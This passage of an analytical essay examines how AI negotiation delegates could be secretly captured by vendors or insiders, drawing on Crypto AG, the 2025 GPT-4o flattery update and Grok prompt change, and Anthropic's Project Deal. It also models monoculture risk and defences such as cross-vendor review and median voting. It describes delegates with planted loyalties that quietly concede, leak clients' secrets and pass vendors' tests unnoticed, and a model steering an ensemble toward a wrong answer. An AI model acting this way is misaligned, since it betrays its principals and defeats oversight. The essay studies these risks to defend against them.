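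Two more of the advantages Banerjee describes concern the moment of tampering. A defender with the attacker's skill and computing power could repeat the attacker's method on another model and study what traces it leaves, although Banerjee calls this possible rather than likely. He also expects attackers to have an AI system do the technical work. They would have to tell it what they wanted in more or less plain language, so a company could watch for such requests in its chat logs. Only the vendor can use these methods, not its client. If the captor is the chief executive, the people reading the logs work for the captor. The logs could also miss someone who only wants to add a sentence to a system prompt, since they can type it without an AI system's help.

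Finally, he argues that a loyalty in one company's model is unlikely to be in another's, so models from different companies can check each other's work. He says this fails if one attacker gets into every company, or if one company pulls so far ahead that no comparable model is left to check it. He thinks the second is more likely than not. Checking is also harder in negotiation. Two models can agree that a piece of code contains a security hole, but two loyal delegates may honestly disagree about whether $230,000 was the right price to accept, so disagreement is much weaker evidence that one of them has been captured.

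On the whole, these advantages help a vendor protect its own models much more than they help a client who suspects the vendor.

### The maker of cipher machines

The closest historical case to correlated capture is Crypto AG, a Swiss company whose machines governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its West German counterpart, the BND, each owned half of the company from 12 June 1970, and the CIA owned all of it from 30 June 1994. The CIA gave it up in 2018.

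Influence over the company began before the purchase. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring's *Operation Rubicon* describes an unwritten agreement of 1953 between Boris Hagelin, Crypto AG's founder, and his friend William Friedman, a cryptologist at the US National Security Agency. Hagelin would sell secure machines only to friendly countries, and American intelligence would be able to read the messages of the rest. After 1970 the owners could alter the designs as they liked, and they directed weaker machines to governments across the Middle East, Latin America and Africa. This was in effect a loyalty with narrow activation, so a government that borrowed a favoured country's machine and found it sound might have learned nothing about its own.

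Estimates of the number of customer countries range from more than sixty, in Dobson and colleagues' article, to more than 120, in DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). Egypt was one of them. In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter invited the leaders of Egypt and Israel to Camp David to negotiate a peace, and Swissinfo gives these talks as its first example of how Crypto AG intercepts influenced world politics. The United States, as mediator, could read messages home that Egypt believed were secret. Iran was also a customer, and Dobson and colleagues name the 1979 American hostage crisis among the events that the intercepts affected. Even now that the interception is public, Egypt and Iran would find it hard to show which terms of their settlements came out differently because of it.

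The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. This protected their own messages, but some of their allies were customers, and an ally's cable could reveal what Moscow had told that ally. A company that avoids the leading vendor but still deals with that vendor's clients is in much the same position.

Customers had reasons for suspicion. In 1986, after a bomb killed people at the La Belle discotheque in West Berlin, President Ronald Reagan announced that the United States had irrefutable proof of Libya's guilt. DW reports that the proof came from messages of the Libyan embassy in East Berlin, and other customers could have asked how Washington had read them. Iran did come to suspect its machines. In 1992 it arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman on a routine visit, and questioned him for nine months, but he knew nothing. Most employees had no idea who owned the company, so their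 assurances to customers were worthless even though they were sincere. UK financial firms may face the same problem, because they mostly rely on vendors' assurances for important outside AI systems.

When customers complained, the company explained the problem away or sold them an upgrade. Dobson and colleagues write that the upgrades were no more secure but usually calmed the customer. An American newspaper described the rigging in 1995, but the operation continued for more than two decades. Many customers lacked the money and experts to design their own machines. Switching vendors might not have helped either, because the BND controlled several other companies developing encryption technology, including AEG Telefunken and Rohde & Schwarz.

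Switzerland's neutrality did not protect the company's customers either. A Swiss parliamentary committee found that the country's foreign intelligence service had known about the secret ownership since 1993 and had not told the responsible minister, according to Electrospaces (2020). The service later worked with the Americans to gather its own intelligence, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*. A client who picks a vendor for its trustworthy home country may be similarly unprotected.

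The machines differed from AI delegates in an important way, because they leaked secrets but did not bargain. Someone in Washington or Munich had to read a message, see that it mattered and get it to a negotiator in time. The customer's diplomats remained loyal and could still refuse a bad offer. In the house sale, the seller would learn from a leak that the buyer can pay $235,000, but the buyer's delegate might still walk away at $231,000. A captured delegate can make the concession itself, and it can do so in a thousand sales at once without anyone having to read the messages.

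In one respect, the capture of an AI vendor is easier to detect than the capture of Crypto AG was. Eavesdropping left no mark in the customer's files, whereas a tilt shows up in prices if somebody has enough comparable deals to look at. However, an AI vendor's clients are less able to inspect the product. A government with good mathematicians could in principle study how its cipher machine worked and find the weakness, but nobody can yet read a large model's parameters that way. A vendor can also change a delegate overnight and change it back before anyone investigates, while Crypto AG had to send out a technician or a new machine.

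### Two changes that users noticed

Nobody seems to have documented a tilt across a whole vendor's negotiations. But twice in the spring of 2025, a single change altered how a chatbot behaved towards its users at large. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It flattered people and endorsed their doubtful ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days. OpenAI had made that change in later training. The other change, the "white genocide" instruction in May, was in a different layer, Grok's prompt.

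These changes were easy to notice because a single odd reply was enough to give them away. Nobody had tried to hide the OpenAI update's effects, and whoever changed Grok's prompt made no effort at subtlety. A one per cent tilt produces no odd replies, so the publicized cases don't show that the public would catch one quickly. They are evidence of how long a conspicuous change survives, but not of how many inconspicuous changes have gone unreported.

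OpenAI's own checks had not stopped the update. The company said its standard tests looked good and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery, and the company went ahead. A vendor testing a new model for negotiators would probably check whether it closes deals and satisfies clients. A slightly tilted delegate could pass both checks, particularly because conceding a little more makes a deal easier to close.

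ChatGPT's users also had an advantage that negotiators lack, because they could post the strange replies online and find that others had received the same. A company that suspects its delegate of conceding too much would have to publish its prices, and perhaps its reservation values, to make the comparison, and its counterparties could use that information against it.

### Project Deal: people who lost money and did not notice

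Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people notice when their delegate gets them worse terms. In December 2025, the company set up a market where 69 of its San Francisco employees could trade used belongings, with $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed each person, usually for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their delegate should behave. The delegates then posted items, made offers and closed deals on Slack, and nobody could intervene or approve a sale.

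Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants learned about this difference, and which version counted, only after the survey. In the version that counted, which used only Opus, the delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people handed over the actual goods.

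In the mixed markets, people with Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Among items that sold in more than one version of the market, an Opus seller received $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, a difference of 12 or 13 per cent of the average price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic warns that its estimates of the price effects may be too high if Opus delegates were also better at finding good opportunities.

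Yet participants rated the deals as equally fair. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus delegates averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku delegates 4.06. People with Opus were slightly more satisfied with individual deals, but the difference could have been chance. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. They could see the outcomes of all four markets while ranking, which a client in ordinary life could not.

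The evidence that people noticed nothing is weaker than it looks. If 65 per cent of such people truly preferred their Opus result, a sample of only 28 would show a statistically significant preference about three times in ten. People also compared different collections of goods, so someone might reasonably rank a market higher because they got a book they wanted, even at a bad price. The two fairness averages could also hide Haiku's losses if the ends of the scale stood for unfairness to the buyer and unfairness to the seller, because its losses in the two roles would then cancel out. Project Deal does show that a loss of about an eighth of the price can go without any clear complaint, and the $3,000 tilt in the house sale was much smaller, at 1.3 per cent.

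The participants were volunteers from the company that made the models, trading for small sums with money Anthropic had given them. People selling a house would examine the result more closely, but they would usually have only one sale to examine and no second version to compare it with.

Instructions to bargain harder made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices, and buyers who did the same paid no less than others. Haiku's clients therefore probably could not have made up for their disadvantage by telling it to be tough. We don't know whether such an instruction would work on a captured delegate, so a client who suspects a tilt shouldn't count on it.

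Project Deal did not test capture. Haiku was loyal but negotiated worse, and the money it lost went to whoever happened to be on the other side. A principal can guard against this kind of loss by comparing models before choosing one, since a weak negotiator does badly in ordinary tests. But a captured Opus that conceded too much only when negotiating with a certain company would do as well in those tests as a loyal one, and its client might have chosen it because of those results.

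## What spreading delegates over several vendors changes

If every vendor is equally likely to be captured, spreading delegates over more vendors does not change the expected share of captured delegates. If *p* is the chance of capture and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the vendors' shares of all delegates, the expected captured share is *ps*₁ + *ps*₂ + …, which equals *p* because the shares add up to one. A principal with a single delegate also faces the chance *p*, whichever vendor it picks. However, spreading delegates makes small losses more common and very large ones much rarer.

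### One vendor against five

Suppose each vendor has a 5 per cent chance of capture, independently of the others. With one vendor, there is a 5 per cent chance that every delegate is captured and a 95 per cent chance that none is. With five vendors of equal size, the chance that all are captured is 0.05⁵, about 3 in 10 million. The chance that at least three are captured, and with them most delegates, is 0.12 per cent. But the chance that at least one is captured rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. In most of those cases only one vendor is captured, which affects a fifth of the delegates.

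The concentration index also measures this bunching. The variance of the captured share is *p*(1 − *p*) times the index, and the index is 1 for a single vendor and 0.2 for five equal ones. With Menlo Ventures' market shares, the index is 0.278 and the chance that most delegates are captured would be about 0.5 per cent, which is four times the chance with five equal vendors and a tenth of the chance with one.

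Spreading looks less favourable when we count negotiations instead of delegates, because more negotiations can be expected to include a captured delegate. With one vendor, the expected share of two-party talks that include one is 5 per cent, and in all of those both delegates are captured. With five vendors and random matching, the share rises to 8.8 per cent, because the parties usually have different vendors and either vendor might be captured. However, the expected share in which both delegates are captured falls from 5 to 1.2 per cent.

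Whether this is a good exchange depends on how the harm adds up. If a tilt costs a company one per cent of each contract and it can easily absorb that, the distribution hardly matters to it. Across a whole market, though, losing every delegate probably does much more than five times the harm of losing a fifth of them. While most delegates are loyal, a captured vendor's clients can compare their prices with the ones loyal delegates negotiate. If all delegates are captured, the tilted price becomes the market price, and clients have no honest price to compare it with.

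But spreading delegates over several vendors makes secrets harder to keep. If a company tells all its delegates that it will run out of cash in March, one captured vendor is enough to leak it, and using five vendors instead of one raises the chance of a leak from 5 to 23 per cent.

Even in a diverse market, a client can depend on a single vendor. In the five-vendor market, a company that gives all hundred of its supplier negotiations to one vendor still has a 5 per cent chance of a hundred tilted deals. If it divides them equally among the five, the average is still five tilted deals, but the chance of sixty or more is only 0.12 per cent. Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, draw the same distinction for computer failures, between correlation within a firm and correlation across firms. Two communities with a single charter to negotiate can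 spread the work only by using several vendors within that negotiation.

### What a common cause does to the figures

If a fifth of each vendor's 5 per cent risk comes from a common cause, such as a corrupt operator at a cloud they all rent from, there is a 1 per cent chance of an event that captures all five together. Each vendor also has a separate risk of 4.04 per cent, which keeps its total at 5 per cent. The chance that all five are captured is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404⁵, or just over 1 per cent.

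| | One vendor | Five, independent | Five, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share captured | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| All delegates captured | 5% | 0.00003% | 1.0% |
| Most delegates captured | 5% | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| At least some captured | 5% | 23% | 19% |

Total capture is now about 32,000 times as likely as it would be if the risks were independent, and adding vendors barely reduces the chance. It is 1.16 per cent with two vendors and 1.01 per cent with three, and no number of vendors brings it below 1 per cent. If the risks were independent, each additional vendor would divide the chance by twenty. A buyer who already has two or three vendors should therefore worry more about what those vendors share than about adding another.

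Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, find a similar pattern in errors that no attacker caused. If developers train *t* models on independent sets of data, and each has a chance *q* of getting a certain case wrong, the chance that all get it wrong is *q* to the power *t*. If the models share data and the fault lies in that data, retraining on it does not help much. Their example is a small group of qualified applicants who are missing from the shared data, so that every model may reject them. An attacker who poisons the data can presumably do more damage than an accidental gap, because the attacker chooses which case goes wrong.

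The models' behaviour alone is not enough to determine the size of the common part, because the estimate depends on the analyst's assumptions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that the estimated agreement between models beyond chance can fall almost to zero once the analyst accounts for some questions being harder than others.

### When concentration makes an attack pay

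These calculations assume that capture strikes vendors at random. In *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*, a paper for insurers, Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019) observe that this assumption suits opportunistic attackers, who don't care whom they hit, better than attackers who select a target. Capturing a vendor takes effort, so an attacker who does it has presumably selected that vendor.

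Suppose capturing a vendor costs *C*, whatever the vendor's size. The hidden beneficiary takes part in *N* negotiations and gains *g* from each one in which the other side's delegate is captured. Capturing a vendor with share *s* then gains the beneficiary *gNs*, so it is profitable if *s* is greater than *C*/(*gN*).

Suppose the developer who sells houses has a thousand buyers, gains $3,000 per sale and must spend $1 million to capture a vendor. If one vendor represents all the buyers, capturing it brings in $3 million. If five vendors represent a fifth each, capturing one brings in only $600,000, which is less than the cost, so the developer captures none. Capture is profitable only when a vendor represents more than a third of the buyers. With Menlo's figures, the leader at 40 per cent would be worth capturing and OpenAI at 27 per cent would not. Under this model, spreading delegates over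 several vendors therefore reduces the expected share captured, in this example from all of them to none.

Spreading delegates over several vendors deters only medium-sized attackers. A developer with ten thousand buyers would gain $6 million, before costs, from capturing each of the five vendors. It would capture them all and make a profit of $25 million, compared with $29 million from a single vendor. For a developer that large, any vendor with more than 3.3 per cent of the market is worth attacking.

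Spreading also deters less when the captor can profit from either side, for instance by selling favours to whichever party pays. The captor's gain then depends on the vendor's exposure, meaning the share of talks in which at least one party uses it, which is larger than its market share. A vendor with a fifth of the delegates is involved in 36 per cent of two-party talks. If there are a thousand talks and the captor gains $3,000 from each one involving the vendor, capturing it is worth $1.08 million, slightly more than it costs. A second vendor would add only 28 percentage points, or $840,000, which is less than the cost of capture, so the captor would stop at one.

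The risk of discovery strengthens the case for spreading. If each attempt has a one in five chance of being exposed, an attacker gets past a single vendor undetected four times out of five, but gets past five in a row only about a third of the time. Banerjee's point that defenders need to catch an attacker only once matters more when the attacker has to make more attempts.

### Whether a larger vendor is harder to capture

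The assumption that every vendor costs the same to capture is the easiest to challenge. A vendor with more revenue can pay for better security, and more people examine its models. If the cost of capture grows faster than market share, a large vendor gives the attacker a worse return than a small one, and concentration protects clients. For this to hold with Menlo's market shares, the leader would have to be forty times as hard to capture as a vendor with one per cent.

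Computer security specialists have debated a similar question since *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) criticised Microsoft's dominance. Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and worms such as Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer had the same weaknesses. The paper distinguishes redundancy from diversification. A spare copy of the same system protects against a random fault but not against an attack that can reach both copies. By the same reasoning, a second delegate from the same vendor is no check on the first.

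Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after co-writing the report, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). He later debated Dave Aucsmith in print over whether software monocultures existed and what they would mean. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003), Geer compared them to single-crop farming, which needs ever more energy and fertiliser to keep it going.

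*CyberInsecurity* also contains the best argument for relying on few vendors. It says that society can identify unique and valuable targets, such as air traffic control, and concentrate its defences around them. The danger it described came from the millions of ordinary computers at the edge of the network, whose owners had little skill and which infected one another. A captured model reaches all its clients from the vendor instead of spreading between them like a worm, and the vendor's training systems are much more like air traffic control than like a household computer. A few well-guarded vendors might therefore be safer than fifty careless ones.

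Large vendors are also more likely to be scrutinised, and their bias is easier to detect. Finke and Casper's study of models' bias towards their makers covered seven large companies, and researchers may never study a small vendor's model this way. If a vendor has forty times as many comparable deals, an investigator can detect a tilt about six times smaller, because random variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of deals.

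However, much of this protection fails if the captor runs the vendor. Crypto AG's owners kept their secret for decades even though the company had many customers. A large vendor can require more people to approve a change, but requiring three approvals instead of one makes bribery perhaps several times as expensive, far less than forty times.

Microsoft moved towards diversity in 2006, when it announced that Windows Vista would scramble code so that an attack that worked on one computer would be less likely to work on another. CIO Insight reports that Geer felt vindicated. But this kind of diversity offers little protection against capture, because the vendor controls the scrambling, and every copy of a model with a secret loyalty would still have that loyalty.

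Evidence about how hard it is to capture a vendor could settle much of the dispute. Vendors of different sizes could let a trusted tester try to plant a harmless bias, then record how many employees have to cooperate and how long the bias lasts. If the number of people needed rises steeply with vendor size, the case for spreading delegates over small vendors weakens. It also matters whether past tampering came mostly from outsiders and engineers or from company leaders, but too few cases are known to say.

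A principal with a determined enemy should choose a vendor differently from one who fears bias across the market. If a mining company wants to influence the charter for one valley, it will go after whichever vendor the community uses, regardless of that vendor's market share. The community should pick the vendor that is hardest to capture, which may well be a large one.

### Why clients may crowd into one vendor

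In the example of the thousand house buyers, suppose the leading vendor's delegate gets each client $200 more than any rival's would. While the leader has 333 clients, capturing its delegate would bring the developer $999,000, less than the attack would cost. The next buyer to join gains $200 but makes the attack worthwhile, and all 334 clients then lose $3,000 each. The delegate's price does not reflect this effect. The risk also looks small to each buyer, because a 5 per cent chance of losing $3,000 costs $150 on average, less than the $200 they would give up by choosing another vendor.

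In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show that a shared tool can leave all its users worse off even without an attacker. In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

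If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the next name on the same list, including any mistake in it, whereas a separate evaluator would have assessed the candidates afresh. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts, which may do better to rank the remaining candidates anew than to hire the runner-up from its first list. A rival that hires first with a more accurate ranking also tends to leave worse candidates behind. Under certain conditions, the algorithm is each firm's best choice whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

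The effect depends on how ranking errors are modelled. In the Mallows model, a standard one, there is always some level of algorithm accuracy at which it occurs, while in Plackett-Luce, another standard model, sharing makes no difference. The effect can also be small. In an example with three candidates, the total quality of the hires falls by about 4 per cent, and in one with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that losses this small would be hard to notice. Losses of this size from a tilt would be hard to notice too.

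Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice as much as what selfish choices produce, however many firms and tools there are. This holds if the tools are more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than the wrong way round. If the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, the limit rises to five times. If the rankings can be arbitrarily bad, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. In their example, every firm's best choice is a shared tool that ranks one valuable candidate first and worthless ones straight after, so only the first firm to hire gets anyone useful.

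Capture violates the condition behind the reassuring limit. A purchasing delegate that always prefers the hidden beneficiary to a better supplier gets that pair wrong every time, so the formula gives no limit. The actual loss might still be small if the beneficiary rarely bids, because the formula covers the worst case.

As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, everyone who uses the shared tool gets the same fault, and each user chooses without counting the effect on the rest. Their assumption that firms compete for one pool of candidates mostly does not apply, because two buyers with different suppliers take nothing from each other. In the house sale, the buyer's loss is also the seller's gain, so a tilted negotiation moves money without necessarily reducing the total. The assumption that firms know how accurate each tool is also fails. In the hiring model, fully informed firms still choose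 the shared algorithm, whereas a house buyer who knew the leading vendor was captured would leave. Clients will therefore crowd into a captured vendor only if they can't see the capture or they underestimate how much their own numbers make it more likely.

Insurance might make clients pay for that risk. Böhme and Kataria say that correlation inside a firm affects whether it wants cover, while correlation across an insurer's clients affects the premium. They class insider attacks as highly correlated inside a firm but barely correlated across firms, which should make them fairly easy to insure. But a bribed engineer at an AI vendor is in effect an insider at every client, so the claims would arrive together. An insurer could charge more to clients of the leading vendor, which would encourage some to move. It might also refuse to sell cover, as reinsurers did in the early 2000s when, according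 to Böhme and colleagues, they feared a "cyber hurricane". Insurance also wouldn't compensate clients who never notice the tilt, because they wouldn't make a claim.

### Share caps and disclosure

Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. The same cap on delegates would be rather weak, because a vendor with 50 per cent of the market would supply at least one side in 75 per cent of two-party negotiations and both sides in 25 per cent. In the example with a thousand house buyers, a cap of one third would be enough. Against the developer with ten thousand buyers, the cap would have to be about 3 per cent, which would require more than thirty vendors. A regulator would not know either developer's budget.

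A cap also forces some clients to use a delegate they consider worse. In Project Deal, the gap between Anthropic's strongest and smallest models was worth about an eighth of the price. The gap between competing vendors' best models is probably much smaller, but a client might reasonably refuse to lose even two per cent for certain to avoid a small risk of losing one. The leading vendor would have less reason to improve once it could take no more clients, and the small vendors that received the rest might have weaker security. A cap on brands alone would achieve little if the brands all ran on the same model.

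Governments and trade associations could more easily cap their own purchases. A ministry that gives no vendor more than a third of its negotiations limits its losses without telling anyone else what to buy, although it has to review several vendors' security and train staff on several systems. Geer and colleagues also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces so that customers could leave. If principals could move their instructions and negotiation records between vendors in a standard format, they could at least spread their delegates over several vendors without starting from scratch each time.

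Disclosure is less burdensome than a cap. If each party states which brand, model and cloud its delegate uses, two principals can discover before negotiating that they share a vendor, and one of them can switch. However, the parties can't learn from these disclosures whether a vendor has been captured.

Public disclosure would also help attackers. The mining company would learn which vendor to approach, and a counterparty could practise tricking the same model before the talks. The parties could instead give their details to a regulator or an intermediary, who would tell them only whether any component matched. Even then, a brand that sends different requests to different models would have to report which models it might use, and report again whenever it changed them.

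## Combining several vendors in one negotiation

A principal with only one negotiation, such as a community settling its charter, can still involve more than one vendor in the talks, or make it hard to predict which vendor it will use. The table compares using a single delegate with four such arrangements. It again assumes that each vendor has an independent 5 per cent chance of capture, and that every vendor working for the principal knows the principal's reservation value.

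| Arrangement | Captured vendors control this side's terms | The reservation value leaks |
|---|---|---|
| One delegate | 5% | 5% |
| One negotiates, another reviews | 0.25% | 10% |
| Three propose, the median goes out | 0.7% | 14% |
| Vendor drawn at random | 5% | 5% |
| The two sides use different vendors | 5% | 5% |

The last two arrangements look useless here because their benefits lie elsewhere, in deterring attackers and in keeping the two sides' secrets apart.

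### A second vendor reviews the terms

The first vendor's delegate negotiates a draft agreement but has no authority to sign it. Software on the principal's machine then sends the draft, with the full record of messages, to a delegate from a second vendor. This reviewer compares the terms with the principal's instructions and with similar deals, then approves the draft or objects to it. The record has to come from the software because a disloyal negotiator could write a summary that makes bad terms look like the best available.

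If the negotiator's vendor is captured, the review limits the tilt but does not remove it. Suppose loyal delegates settle the house sale at $230,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $1,500, and the reviewer objects to any price above $232,000. The reviewer would stop about three quarters of the deals that a captured delegate had tilted by $3,000, but also 9 per cent of honest ones. A captured delegate that guessed the threshold could settle at $231,900 and pass every time. Lowering the threshold to $231,000 would cut the possible tilt to about $1,000, but the reviewer would then object to a quarter of honest deals. The reviewer is also more likely to notice a bad concession than a failure to ask for something, such as a roof repair.

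A captured reviewer can't rewrite the draft, but it can object to good terms until the buyer offers more or loses the house. Losing the house would benefit a rival buyer.

### Three propose and the median goes out

In each round, the principal's software sends the same record to delegates from three vendors. Each delegate proposes a price, and the software sends the middle price to the other side. The delegates decide by majority vote whether to accept a counteroffer.

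Suppose the two loyal delegates propose $228,000 and $229,500. If the captured one proposes $235,000, the median is $229,500, and if it proposes $220,000, the median is $228,000. Whatever it proposes, the median stays within the range set by the other two. If the offer were the average instead, the captured delegate could move it outside that range, to $230,833 by proposing $235,000 or to $252,500 by proposing $300,000.

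The captured delegate can still choose where in the range the offer falls. If a loyal third delegate would have proposed $228,600, capture costs the buyer up to $900 in that round, and the captured delegate can side with the higher proposal in every later round. The potential loss grows when the loyal delegates disagree more. If they propose $226,000 and $232,000, the captured delegate can place the offer anywhere in that $6,000 range.

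An attacker needs to capture at least two of the three vendors to control the offer completely. The chance of capturing exactly two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.71 per cent, and the chance of capturing all three is 0.05³, or 0.01 per cent, for a total of 0.7 per cent. Adding the common cause from the earlier example, which captures every vendor at once 1 per cent of the time, doubles the total to 1.5 per cent.

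The protection also weakens when the deal has more than one term. Suppose the buyer needs time to move and would pay extra for a late closing date. One loyal delegate proposes $228,000 with closing in 30 days, and the other $232,000 with closing in 90. The captured delegate proposes $235,000 and 20 days. If the software takes the median of each term separately, the buyer offers $232,000 with closing in 30 days, a combination neither loyal delegate proposed, and pays the higher price without getting the extra time. The software should instead choose among whole packages, for instance by having the delegates vote on them. A captured delegate can still cast the deciding vote whenever the two loyal delegates disagree.

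Clauses written in words have no median, so somebody has to merge the drafts. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a system in which six language models draft and refine answers in two layers and a seventh writes the final version. The system won 49.2 per cent of comparisons with an older GPT-4 model. When the researchers told one of the six to argue for the opposite conclusion, the system's win rate fell to 37.9 per cent, which eliminated the gain from combining models. The models date from 2024, and larger ones were harder to mislead when they wrote the final version. Still, a community that lets one delegate blend three drafts of a charter shouldn't expect the protection that the median gives a house buyer.

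Even a single price usually goes out with a message, and a captured delegate writing that message can hint that the buyer would pay more. Using a fixed template avoids this but also gives up any skill in persuasion.

### Drawing the vendor by lot

Here the principal's computer picks one of several approved vendors at random just before the talks, and that vendor's delegate handles the whole negotiation. If that vendor has been captured, nothing limits how far its delegate can tilt the outcome.

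However, the attacker can't tell in advance which vendor to capture. As with the developer facing five vendors, capturing one of them brings in only a fifth of the gain on average. Suppose each vendor costs $1 million to capture. If a community always uses the same vendor, a mining company would attack once a tilted charter was worth more than $1 million to the company. If the community draws from five, the charter would have to be worth more than $5 million. Venice used a similar method to choose its head of state, the doge. Wolf and colleagues describe a procedure with five random draws and four secret votes, meant to stop any one family from controlling the result.

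The draw has to come late, because a charter may take months to negotiate and an early draw would give an attacker time to find out which vendor won and approach it. Drawing again for each session would prevent this, but it would also expose the community's secrets to more vendors.

Drawing lots also makes it fairer to compare vendors' results, because a company that chooses freely may send its hardest negotiations to its favourite delegate. Even so, if prices in similar deals have a standard deviation of 5 per cent, a company drawing from five vendors needs roughly 700 negotiations for an 80 per cent chance of detecting one of them tilting prices by 1.3 per cent.

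### Agreeing never to share a vendor

At the market shares reported by Menlo Ventures, two parties share a vendor 28 per cent of the time. To avoid this, they could give an intermediary sealed lists of their components, as suggested earlier, and if any entry matches, toss a coin to decide who switches. The lists need to be sealed because a seller who knew the buyer's vendor could claim to use the same one to try to force the buyer onto a weaker delegate.

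A captured vendor can still bias the negotiation against its own client. If the hidden beneficiary is the seller, the agreement to use different vendors does not help, since the seller already knows its own lowest acceptable price. The agreement does help against a captor that sells favours to whichever side pays, because that captor no longer learns both reservation values from one vendor. In a market of five equal vendors, it lowers the chance that both delegates are captured from 1.2 to 0.25 per cent, but slightly raises the chance that at least one is, from 8.8 to 9.75 per cent, because the talks now always involve two vendors.

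### Protecting the terms and protecting the secret

Using three vendors to protect the terms raises the chance of a leak from 5 per cent to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. The median does not help against a leak, because a seller who has learned that the buyer can pay $235,000 can refuse the computed offer and wait for a higher one.

The buyer can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the reservation value, $235,000, on their own machine. A short program with no language model stores this number and blocks any offer above it. In each round, the program gives the delegates only a ceiling for that round, such as $229,500. Delegates that propose prices need only that ceiling, the earlier offers and the prices of similar houses. A reviewer needs only the draft, the record and the buyer's conditions.

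The program should not tell delegates whether a price they choose is acceptable. If the buyer's limit lies within a known $10,000 range, a delegate could find it to within $10 by asking ten questions, halving the range each time. The ceilings the program releases also reveal something about the limit, since it can't be lower than the last one released.

Such secrecy leaves the buyer to decide how fast the ceiling rises, which is much of the work they hired a delegate to do. It also works much better for negotiating a single price than for negotiating a charter. A delegate can hardly protect its community's most sacred site without knowing which site that is, so the community may prefer to trust one vendor with that knowledge rather than three.

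Dividing the information among vendors can also make deception easier. In another test, Wolf and colleagues had a model answer questions about a story it could not read, with help from six others that had each seen only part of it. The model was right 92.8 per cent of the time with their help and 37.9 per cent without it. When one of the six argued for a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 44.3 per cent. The system was more vulnerable when each model had only part of the story, presumably because fewer models could contradict a false claim. A principal should therefore give all the delegates the same public facts, such as comparable prices, and withhold only what is secret.

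### One vendor on both sides

A vendor that supplies both delegates has a conflict of interest even if nobody has captured it. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) proposes holding AI agents to the duties that the law of agency imposes on human ones. It gives the example that an estate agent cannot represent both buyer and seller, but this is true only in parts of the United States. According to Moneywise, some states ban the practice, known as dual agency, while others regulate it, and sellers may be able to agree to it by ticking a box on a form.

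Zillow's *Selling with one agent on both sides cost home sellers $1.49 billion* (2026) examined about 6.8 million American sales from 2023 to 2025. In 4.7 per cent of them, the same person represented both buyer and seller, an arrangement called dual agency. Zillow compared each sale price with its own estimate from three months earlier, adjusted for local price changes. Sellers with a dual agent typically got about $2,165 less. Zillow explains that an agent who finds the buyer keeps the whole commission, and gains far more from that than from a slightly higher price. Zillow runs a public listing site and has its own interest in how agents sell houses. Sellers who accept a dual agent may also differ from others, for example by wanting a quick sale.

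Kadiyali, Prince and Simon (2012), in *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate a Cause for Concern?*, analysed 10,888 sales on Long Island, New York, from 2004 to 2007 and found that dual agency had no overall effect on price. But this average concealed two opposite effects. In their working paper, *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate Transactions a Cause for Concern?*, they suggest that agents sometimes persuaded sellers to ask for more because they already had a willing buyer, and at other times pressed sellers to accept less. They thought a ban would do little good. For AI delegates, these opposite effects matter more than the average. A captured vendor that favoured buyers in half its negotiations and sellers in the other half would also show no average effect, so an investigator has to look at who gained in each deal.

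American legal ethics rules generally reject the argument that lawyers in one firm can avoid each other's conflicts of interest by working separately. Vendors might make a similar argument, that two separate instances of a model never see each other's conversations. Under *Rule 1.10* (2023), a model rule for American lawyers, a conflict that bars one lawyer from representing a client generally bars everyone else in the firm. The firm can sometimes avoid this by screening the lawyer from the case, but only if the conflict came with that lawyer from a previous firm. A 2018 opinion listed on the Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* page likewise holds that screening cannot separate a firm's existing members from one another's conflicts.

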